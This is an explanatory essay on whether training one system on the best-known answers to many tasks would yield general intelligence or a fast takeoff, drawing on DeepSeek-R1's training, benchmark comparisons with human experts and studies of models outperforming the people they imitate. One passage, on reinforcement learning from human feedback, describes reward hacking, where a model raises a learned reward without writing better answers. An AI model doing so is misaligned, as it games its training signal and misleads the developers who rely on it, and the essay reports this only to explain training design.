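# Whether training on the best-known answers to many tasks produces general intelligence

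## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system whose abilities cover roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how to build one and how they would recognise it. One simple proposal is to collect a very large number of hard tasks from every field that has them, pair each task with its best-known answer, meaning the best anyone has produced so far, and train a single system until it matches them all.

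Some answers in the collection would be the best possible, and others might not be. A competition mathematics problem has one correct answer, which nobody can improve on once it is found. Someone may still find a shorter route through ten thousand towns than the current record. For a difficult medical case, the best-known answer is a specialist's diagnosis, which may be wrong.

In 2023, commenters on LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI risk, debated a version of this proposal under *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity. The commenter who proposed it thought it could lead to general intelligence, but also saw it as a reason to doubt runaway growth, because a system that has solved all its tasks gets no further signal to improve. In this version, a computer must be able to grade the tasks, and people must be able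 to attempt them, to provide a human score for comparison. Even the top 1 per cent of people must fall short of full marks. The tasks must also come in too many variants for any model to memorise.

Training a system on the best-known answers to many tasks raises three questions. Would the system outdo every individual human? Would its combined performance amount to general intelligence? What would it imply for the claim that AI will pass very quickly from human level to far beyond it? A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next, though it is easy to assume that it does.

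Without any training, a table that stored every task next to its best-known answer would outperform any person across the whole set, since nobody knows the best answers in algebra, route planning and dermatology at once. But if one number in a stored problem changed, the table would have no answer to return. Hardly anyone would call the table intelligent, so outperforming every individual doesn't settle whether a system has general intelligence. A trained system differs from the table to the extent that it can handle problems that aren't stored there. How much that ability should count depends on the definition of general intelligence, since some definitions are based on what a system can do across many tasks and others on how efficiently it acquires new skills.

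Real systems show a milder form of the same gap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects but fail at some basic tasks, and pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

General intelligence would not settle the third question either. A generally intelligent system might improve little further because its tasks are limited or chips are scarce. Or it might be good enough at AI research to build a stronger successor, which builds another. We can't tell which would happen from the system's score on the original tasks. The third is even possible without the second, since a system that is very bad at law and cooking but excellent at designing AI could set off very rapid progress while failing most definitions of general intelligence.

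### One problem through three stages of training

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set using material called training data. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the target. To train the model, developers compute the loss on a batch of examples, shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many times.

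Developers do it in stages, and a single problem can show what each stage adds. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company's paper on its reasoning model of that name, printed a suitable one. For a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

Squaring twice gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0, which has four real roots. Three of them fail in the original equation because a square root cannot be negative. The remaining root, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, is the answer, and it equals 1 when a = 3. A careless solver who adds all four roots gets 0.

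In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model text from across the internet, and the target is always the next token. Suppose a web page works through the equation for a = 3 and ends with "so x = 1". After the equals sign, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If "1" got a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

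The result is a base model, which has learned a good deal of mathematics but only continues text. Given the equation, it might well continue with the next exercise on a worksheet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

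**Worked examples.** In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on questions paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss. For the equation, the answer would be a complete solution, including the squaring, the check on the roots and the final line. The model's loss falls as it gives more probability to each token of that solution.

This is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce the answers or actions in its data. Pre-training is also imitation learning, with whatever people happened to write as the data. The loss measures how far the output is from a particular text, so it favours correct answers only if the text is correct. It also doesn't reward a valid solution for being shorter than the example. If the example's answer were 0 because its writer had mistakenly added up all four roots, training would push the model towards 0. DeepSeek-AI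 make the stronger claim that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of the human examples and keeps it from finding better routes that people would not take. They relied on a different method for this reason.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts without being shown an answer to copy, and developers reward the ones that score well. A verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, scores each attempt. For the equation, the verifier can be very crude because it only has to compare the last line of an attempt with the stored answer.

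DeepSeek-AI had the model write 16 attempts at each question. Suppose that 4 of the 16 reach the right expression and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. (The company also rewarded correct layout, which can be left aside.) Each attempt *i* then gets an "advantage", its reward compared with those of its own group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

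The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less so. The method also limits the credit for any single large change in probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. When all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

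This procedure does not favour the textbook solution. An attempt that sets y = √(a + x), and so avoids the fourth-degree equation, gets the same credit as one that works through the squaring.

DeepSeek-AI tested the method alone by applying it directly to a base model, without first training the model on worked examples, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, its accuracy rose during training from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers used the most common answer from repeated attempts. That is well above the average human entrant's score, though the best entrants score far higher than the average. The equation above comes from the same training run. An intermediate version of the model squared twice, reached the fourth-degree equation, wrote "wait" and started again from the beginning,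 although no one had given it examples of doing so.

Many tasks have no stored answer to compare with. For these, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict the choices, and use its prediction as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The prediction only approximates quality, so a model can learn to raise it without writing better answers, a failure known as reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI did not use learned rewards for mathematics and code. In the last round of training for R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Training on a broad collection of tasks would often run into this problem, because medicine, law and writing have far fewer reliable verifiers than algebra.

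Developers measure what the training achieved by running the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If an equation on the benchmark was also in the training data, a correct answer may be recall. A new equation of the same type is a better test, and one the giant table would fail. A held-out task is more demanding still, because the training data contains no tasks of that kind. For example, developers might train a model on algebra and then test it on planning a factory timetable.

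### How closely present systems fit the proposal

They fit it in part, because developers train them both on answers written by people, including experts, and on scored attempts. The finished R1 is the best-documented case of this mixture. Newer models have since scored higher, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still treats R1's recipe as the de facto reference for training models to reason by reinforcement learning.

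That recipe alternates between copying examples and reinforcement learning. The model first trains on a few thousand worked examples, which according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) included R1-Zero solutions that human annotators had filtered and corrected. A round of reinforcement learning follows, with verifiers and a small added reward for sticking to one language, since R1-Zero had tended to mix English and Chinese. The model then copies a much larger set of examples. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) puts this set at about 600,000 reasoning solutions, which the model wrote and the company filtered for correctness, plus about 200,000 samples on other matters. The last round is reinforcement learning with both verifiers and learned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, explains that the model's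 reasoning has to be solid before developers can risk using learned rewards, which are easier to game.

Most of the reasoning solutions that R1 copied were machine-generated and were selected because they were correct, not because they were the best known. A verifier that checks only the final line can't distinguish an elegant solution from a clumsy one or a lucky guess. This hardly matters for a question with one correct answer, but for the route through ten thousand towns, the proposal needs a score that keeps rising as the route gets shorter, which a correctness check doesn't provide.

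The balance between the two methods has been shifting toward reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reinforcement learning for *DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared in January 2025, took 147,000 hours of chip time, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training its base model, or about 5 per cent of the total. By 2026, single experiments on how reinforcement learning scales were using 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, and the method's share of the computing used to train leading models was growing. Developers still use imitation too, and they make heavy use of distillation, in which a smaller "student" model copies the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so the answers it imitates need not be human.

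### What "fast takeoff" means

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff here means one that takes days to months. A system that matched every best-known answer would be near the start of that transition. It would outperform any one person across the whole set of tasks, but only match the best human result on each one.

Writers use the same words for different takeoff speeds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the terms, called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Others call even a few years fast, arguing that governments could hardly respond in that time.

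Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whom Yudkowsky names in the interview as his main technical opponent, prefers to measure takeoff by economic growth. One commenter under *Full Transcript* summarises Christiano's forecast as GDP doubling over about four years before it doubles in a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's scenario is called "slow takeoff", but it would still be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had.

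## What it means to do better than any single human

A system could have a higher total score than every person alive and still lose to an expert in each subject. Whether that makes it "superhuman" depends on which human result it has to beat. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), Tom Cunningham distinguished four standards, which he called weak, medium, strong and super-strong.

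### Cunningham's four standards

Take a set of questions with numerical answers. For each question, let a be the correct answer, c the computer's answer and hᵢ the answer of person i, out of m people. E means the average over all the questions. Cunningham squares the errors, so guessing too high costs as much as guessing too low. The computer's error is E[(a − c)²], and it meets a standard if that error is no larger than the matching human figure:

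- weak, the average human's error: (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²]
- medium, the error of the averaged human answer: E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ)²]
- strong, the error of the best single human: minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²]
- super-strong, the error of the per-question best: E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²]

(Cunningham's own formulas contain two slips. They divide by n although there are m people, and the last one picks the smallest signed difference before squaring, so a wild overestimate would count as the best answer.)

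The strong and super-strong formulas differ only in where the minimum appears. For the best single human, we add up each person's errors over the whole set and then pick the person with the lowest total. For the per-question best, we pick the person with the lowest error on each question and then add up those errors, so nobody has to be good at more than one question.

Either the medium or the strong standard can be the higher one. Suppose two people guess the height of a 100-metre hill. If they say 90 and 110, their average is exactly right, though each is 10 metres out. If they say 100 and 140, their average is 20 metres out, though the first person is exactly right. Averaging helps when errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, but it can also dilute a good answer with a bad one.

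"Super-strong" is also not always the hardest standard. With guesses of 90 and 110 metres, each guess is 10 metres out, but the average is exactly right. This can't happen on a test where answers are either right or wrong and the group votes, because a vote can only pick an answer that somebody gave.

Cunningham lists five mechanisms by which an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. He thinks imitators can easily meet the weak, medium and strong standards, and he regards the super-strong standard as the interesting case.

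### Three specialists

Most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong. Suppose a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer take one with equal numbers of questions on law, medicine and engineering. Each answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly in their own field and 40 per cent in the other two.

| Whose answer counts | Arithmetic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 | 57% |
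| The majority's | 0.144 + 0.432 + 0.016 | 59% |
| The specialist's in the question's field | 0.9 | 90% |
| The per-question best | 1 − (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) | 96% |

The majority vote on a legal question is right when at least two of the three people are right. All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, the lawyer and exactly one colleague with probability 0.9 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.432, and only the two colleagues with probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016. The total is 0.592, and the calculation is the same for the other two fields. Voting hardly helps because the two people who don't know the subject often outvote the one who does.

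A system that scored 60 per cent in every field would beat all three people and their vote overall, but the lawyer would still be right to ignore its legal advice, because the lawyer would score higher in law.

A second group has a polymath who scores 90 per cent in every field and two people who score 40 per cent in every field, instead of three specialists. Its vote also scores 59 per cent, because any question still has one person at 90 and two at 40. But the best single human now scores 90 per cent instead of 57, so the vote falls far below the best individual rather than narrowly beating them.

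Someone can get 90 per cent from the specialists just by sending each question to the one whose field it belongs to. Getting 96 per cent requires picking out the right answer after the specialists have responded, which takes an answer key or a verifier. When the lawyer gets a legal question wrong, there is a 64 per cent chance that the doctor or the engineer got it right, but without a way to check, nobody has a reason to believe them over the lawyer. A collection of best-known answers is an attempt at the higher figure, because someone has already tried to pick the best answer to each task.

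The 96 per cent also assumes that the three people make their mistakes independently. The per-question best would be 90 per cent if the other two missed every question the specialist missed, and 100 per cent if at least one of them always got those questions right. It also rises with the size of the group, even if everyone is guessing. Ten people guessing at random among five options would score about 20 per cent each, but at least one of them would be right on 89 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A system may therefore fall short of the per-question best partly because lucky guesses raise it.

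Cunningham allows the average to be taken over all the questions or only some of them. The best single human in the example scores 57 per cent over all the questions but 90 per cent on the legal ones alone. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a forum post, proposes measuring a machine by how rare a person would have to be to match it, and the result also depends on which questions are included. In the example, nobody can match a score of 60 per cent over all three fields, but one person in three can match it in law.

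Claims about real models often leave this point unclear. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company's GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Taken literally, this means beating the lawyer at law, which is much harder than beating the lawyer's total score across three fields. The remark also comes from the model's developer at a product launch and includes no human scores for comparison. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is highly intelligent but finds it poor at working out what its users want.

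### A mathematics competition between people and a model

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI ran a competition that measured several of these human results on the same problems, taken from its FrontierMath benchmark. The benchmark's 300 questions range from advanced undergraduate work to problems that winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, find challenging. About forty people took part at MIT, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

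The eight teams each solved between 13 and 26 per cent of the problems, with an average of 19 per cent. Together they solved 35 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, the leading model on FrontierMath at the time, solved 22 per cent, or five problems, and each of those five had been solved by at least one team. The model did better than the average team, worse than the best team and much worse than the eight teams combined. Each problem accounted for more than four percentage points, so the model's lead over the average team was less than one problem.

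If each team had an independent 19 per cent chance of solving each problem, the eight teams between them would have solved about 81 per cent of the problems (1 − 0.81⁸). They actually solved 35 per cent because their successes overlapped. Several teams solved the easier problems, and most of the hard ones went unsolved. The 96 per cent in the three-specialist example would probably be lower for the same reason.

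Neither the teams' average score nor their combined score gives a fair comparison with the model. No team had an expert in all four advanced subjects, so the average understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined score gives people eight attempts and the model only one. Epoch AI estimated that a reasonable human score for the competition is between 20 and 30 per cent.

Models also gain from extra attempts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, another 2025 model, solved six of 48 harder problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both runs. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times to see which problems it could solve at least once. Comparing eight teams with eight runs would have been fairer.

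Epoch AI also tried to estimate how people would do on the full FrontierMath benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70 per cent of the competition but only 40 per cent of the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raised the average team's score to about 30 per cent and the combined score to 52 per cent. But the same adjustment put o4-mini-medium at about 37 per cent, when its actual score on the full benchmark was 19 per cent, so Epoch AI doubted the method. It still considered 30 to 50 per cent the most informative human range and expected models to pass that range by the end of 2025.

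Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning, not knowledge, so it picked questions that suited the participants' backgrounds. It thought models were probably already superhuman on the full benchmark if their breadth counted, since no mathematician is familiar with the frontier of every field it covers. On the chosen questions, which removed much of that advantage, the model and the average team performed about equally well.

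These scores are now out of date. By autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* page listed GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks. It also reports that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI disclosed, had access to 28 of the 48 harder problems that GPT-5 Pro attempted, so its models' scores on those problems call for some caution.

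The per-question best score depends on whom we count. Among the eight teams it was 35 per cent. If we include the mathematicians who wrote the problems and their solutions, it is 100 per cent on questions with a correct key, which a model can equal but not exceed.

### An exam too broad for anyone

No individual could do well across all of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts at over 500 institutions contributed the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronouncing Hebrew. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact short answer.

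Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went forward. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked and refined them, and the organisers made the final selection. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) describes a further check for questions that a model got right only with a search tool. The organisers looked at each of these by hand and removed any whose answer was easy to find online.

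The first scores were low, partly because of this filtering. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0 per cent. In the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 reached 25.3 per cent. The highest score as of 12 February 2026 was 48.4 per cent, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). That was slightly below the 50 per cent that Phan and colleagues had thought plausible by the end of 2025. Models have improved since then. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses a set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond instead.

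To estimate how well a model would have to score to beat every individual, we can imagine a mathematician who could answer 90 per cent of the exam's mathematics questions, from every branch of the subject, and knew nothing else. Mathematics makes up 41 per cent of the exam, so the mathematician would score about 37 per cent, or 40 with some lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions. Biology and medicine make up 11 per cent, so an equally gifted biologist would score about 10 per cent, or 14 with lucky guesses. GPT-5 already scored well above that biologist, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored above the mathematician. Real people know something outside their own field, but they know much less than 90 per cent of what is inside it.

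So a model could beat everyone on this exam while getting more than half of it wrong. Live Science put human experts at around 90 per cent in their own domains, a figure that deserves caution because the main results table in the *Nature* paper covers only models. If it is roughly right, the best model of February 2026 resembled the 60 per cent system in the example of the three specialists. It outscored any one person overall but did worse than the relevant expert on most questions.

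Beating every individual on the total score, then, shows little more than breadth. Some of the exam's questions do need depth, including difficult mathematics that nobody can answer by recalling a fact. But one overall percentage doesn't show whether a model answered those correctly or mostly got obscure facts right. The new HLE-Diamond set has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, so separate scores for the two halves could help. A field-by-field comparison with specialists who had the same time and tools as the model would be better still. If the model scored higher than the specialists in every field, that would be evidence of more than breadth.

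Breadth is still useful. Someone with an unusual medical problem may not know which specialist to ask, and wouldn't need to if a single system gave good answers in every field. The system would be less useful if it couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones, because it wouldn't know when to refer people elsewhere. A lawyer who gets 40 per cent of medical questions right usually knows to send the patient to a doctor. Phan and colleagues tested this ability in models by asking how confident they were in each answer and comparing this with how often they were right. GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent, with a calibration error (a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 89 per cent. GPT-5 did better on both, but its calibration error was still 50 per cent.

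A high total can also hide mistakes that hardly any person would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right with one attempt at each prompt, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Repetition alone would produce much of this drop, since four independent attempts, each with a 97 per cent chance of success, all succeed about 89 per cent of the time. Even so, a model could meet all four of Cunningham's standards and still occasionally miscount mugs, because each standard averages over questions.

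### When people decide what counts as right

On some tasks, human judgment defines the right answer. Cunningham's main example is language. A sentence means what people generally take it to mean, so a computer that interpreted an ordinary sentence differently from everyone else would be wrong. He mentions a rare exception, a grammatical English sentence made entirely of the word "buffalo", which almost nobody can interpret without help. Content moderation, deciding which posts break a platform's rules, is similar to language. The correct decision is usually whatever most of the paid raters chose, or what a senior employee decided after reflection.

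A model can still outperform individual people on such tasks. Suppose three raters vote on whether a post breaks the rules, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of giving the usual verdict, meaning the one most raters would give. Each rater will agree with the majority of the three 84 per cent of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it. A model that always gives the usual verdict will agree with the majority about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The model does better because it is more consistent, not because it has a better understanding of the rules.

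The model can't beat the raters' per-question best, which is always 100 per cent because at least two of the three raters agree with the majority on every post. The same is true of any benchmark whose answer key records the judgment of the people in the comparison. Cunningham adds that computers also come out ahead on such benchmarks because they are compared with amateurs, while experts wrote the key.

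Recognising things in photographs is different, because what was in front of the camera doesn't depend on how people label it. Most image benchmarks use labels that people supplied, so a model that spots a dog everyone else missed will be marked wrong. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of things whose identity is already known, or blurring old ones, so that the answer key no longer depends on what people can see in the picture. The test could then show a model doing better than every person on a question.

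The limit also applies only to judging work, not to producing it. Even if readers are the only authority on which summary of an article is best, they can still prefer a computer's summary to every one that a person wrote.

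## How a system trained on people's answers can do better than they do

Cunningham describes five ways a system trained on people's answers can do better than they do. It can cancel out their random mistakes, answer each question as the relevant expert would, combine facts that different people know, find patterns people missed, and use judgments people can't explain. There is solid evidence for the first two and less for the others. All five depend on what the training data contains.

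### Cancelling out mistakes

With numerical answers and squared errors, the first mechanism follows from a short identity. Let h̄ be the average of the m people's answers. Then

(h̄ − a)² = (1/m) Σᵢ (hᵢ − a)² − (1/m) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)²

The squared error of the average answer equals the average squared error of the individual answers minus their variance. Each person's error is (hᵢ − h̄) + (h̄ − a), where hᵢ is their answer, h̄ is the average answer and a is the correct answer. Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives the result, because deviations from an average add up to zero and so the cross term vanishes.

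When two people guess 90 and 110 metres for the 100-metre hill, the average squared error and the spread are both 100, so the average of their guesses has no error. When they guess 100 and 140, the average squared error is 800 and the spread is 400. The difference, 400, is the squared error of their average guess, which is 20 metres too high.

A system trained to minimise its squared error on people's answers learns to give their average answer. Wherever people disagree, this answer has a lower squared error than people do on average, and the difference equals the variance of their answers. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares. If everyone guesses 120, the variance is zero and the average is as wrong as they are. The system beats the best person only if the variance is larger than the gap between people's average squared error and that person's.

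One person's answers also vary, because people get tired or distracted and judge the same case differently on different days. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used this to improve on the diagnoses of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 personality-test scores per patient to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to test these formulas, not to fit them. The table gives the correlation with the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

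| | Psychologist | Formula copying the psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Goldberg fitted 29 formulas, each to copy one psychologist's judgements of patients, and 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When he fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent were still more accurate.

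The formulas also lost something, because a weighted sum can't capture a psychologist's sense that two scores mean more together than apart. Goldberg gave an equation for the net effect:

formula's correlation − psychologist's correlation = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77 for the typical psychologist), and Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46). G is the correlation between those two weighted sums (0.68). C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained in the ratings and in the diagnoses (0.08), so it measures any real insight that the weighted sums miss. The first term, the gain from consistency, is about 0.07, and the second, the loss of insight, is about 0.05. Copying helped because the psychologists' inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than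 their subtler insights raised it.

Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists worked better than copying a typical one. Copying the average brought no further gain, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Neither method corrects a misconception that the whole profession shares, and Goldberg acknowledged this limit by quoting an earlier warning about it. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* later supported the main finding, reporting that formulas with weights from imperfect sources, including simulations of a clinician, still beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes.

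### Chess models that outplay the people they learned from

A language model has billions of weights, so it can learn to reproduce people's mistakes as often as people make them, whereas a formula with 11 weights can't capture a psychologist's errors on a bad day. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that such a model can't beat the best expert in its data if every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. With unlimited data, it learns the average of the experts' probabilities for each answer, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's.

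A model can do better than the people it learned from if it picks its answers differently after training. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At a temperature of 1, the model samples answers with the probabilities it has learned. Lowering the temperature makes it pick the most probable answer more often, and at zero it always picks that answer.

Suppose two chess players face a position with one good move and two blunders. Each plays the good move 40 per cent of the time and a favourite blunder 60 per cent of the time, but their favourite blunders differ. A model that copies both will learn 40 per cent for the good move and 30 per cent for each blunder. At temperature 1 it does no better than either player. At a temperature near zero it almost always plays the good move. Low temperature works like a vote, and it helps here because the players make different mistakes.

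Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess games from Lichess, an online chess site. They trained three models on games between players rated below 1000, below 1300 and below 1500. The models were small, with 50 million weights, and learned only to predict the next character in a written record of moves. The models never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels of difficulty.

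At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At temperature 1 they did not exceed those limits, as the proof predicted. The improvement came largely from a small number of positions. Across 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weaker players often lose, by playing reasonably and then making one terrible move.

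The third model never got past its cap of 1500. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in the data. They measured how widely players' choices varied in common positions and found less variation in the data sets with higher caps. They think a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, whereas a 1500 player has never learned some of what a 2000 player knows. The models may also have been too small, since they played without seeing the board and none got much past 1500, and the experiment didn't rule out either explanation.

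A rating of 1500 was also unimpressive, since it is roughly the average player's rating according to *Transcendence*, a blog post about the same work (Zhang and Malach, 2024). Zhang and Malach took the idea from an earlier chess model, Maia 1, which had also reached about 1500 after learning only from players rated between 1100 and 1200. Models trained on a chess engine's evaluations play far better, but they are not copying human answers.

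How much voting can help depends on how many independent sources there are. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an artificial world of facts about people, places and occupations, with invented names so that no model could have learned them already. They simulated experts who each believed a mixture of true facts and random errors, had them write millions of short paragraphs, and trained a language model on the results. With 100 experts who each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to 20 per cent at temperature 1. The true answer stood out because it was the only one many experts agreed on. Real misconceptions spread from person to person, so a real crowd that was wrong 80 per cent of the time would probably agree on many of its errors.

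### Answering as the right expert would

A model can avoid this problem if the people who know about a subject write most of the text about it. Cunningham observes that language models answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, and also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

Suppose a hydrologist answers 90 per cent of questions about water correctly and 40 per cent of questions about insects, while an entomologist does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 65 per cent. If each wrote 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, a model that copied them would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80 per cent, even at temperature 1. If they wrote equal amounts about both subjects, it would score 65 per cent, the same as each of them. If each wrote 80 per cent of the text on the other's subject, it would score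 50 per cent.

Abreu and colleagues state the general condition for two experts. Let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be their expected scores on question x, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) the shares of the text on that question that each wrote. For a model copying them to beat both, it must be true that

E[(r₁(x) − r₂(x)) · (g₁(x) − g₂(x))] > 0

On average, then, the people who know more about a question must have written more about it. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that the experts are equally likely to answer every question.

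In their artificial world, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and assigned different areas to different experts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each knew only 1 per cent of the facts. The model did better when experts kept more closely to what they knew.

People sometimes write about subjects they don't know well. Cunningham suggests that on subjects such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the people who say the most may be the least accurate. He also suggests that if two specialists each wrote about everything, a model trained on their writing would learn roughly the average of their beliefs, and would do worse than each specialist in that person's own field. Fine-tuning a model on paid workers' answers raises its scores on most benchmarks, but he thinks it may similarly make the model worse at using knowledge that only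 a specialist would have.

A collection of best-known answers depends much less on who writes the most, but the choice of each answer is only as reliable as the check used to make it.

### Switching between experts partway through a task

Many hard tasks take a series of decisions, and the person who is best at the beginning may not be best at the end. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, worked out how a learner can take advantage of this. They describe a task as a series of states, with an action to choose in each. Let Vᵏ(s) be the total reward that expert k would earn on average by taking over in state s and finishing the task alone. The simplest rule is to do whatever the most promising expert would do:

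in state s, act as expert kₛ would, where kₛ = argmaxₖ Vᵏ(s)

They proved that the resulting policy earns at least as much as the best expert from every state:

V(s) ≥ maxₖ Vᵏ(s)

Following one expert for a step keeps that expert's expected total reward the same, and the rule changes expert only when another has a higher expected reward from there on, so a change can only raise the expected total.

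For example, suppose two guides can each lead a traveller over a mountain and then through a marsh. The first succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the mountain and 60 per cent in the marsh, or 54 per cent for the whole trip. The second succeeds 50 per cent of the time on the mountain and 90 per cent in the marsh, or 45 per cent for the whole trip. A traveller who always follows the guide with the better chance of finishing from that point starts with the first and switches to the second after the mountain. The chance of finishing is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. A plain copier of both guides would pick one at random for each leg and finish 0.7 × 0.75, or about 53 per cent, of the time, which is slightly worse than staying with the first guide.

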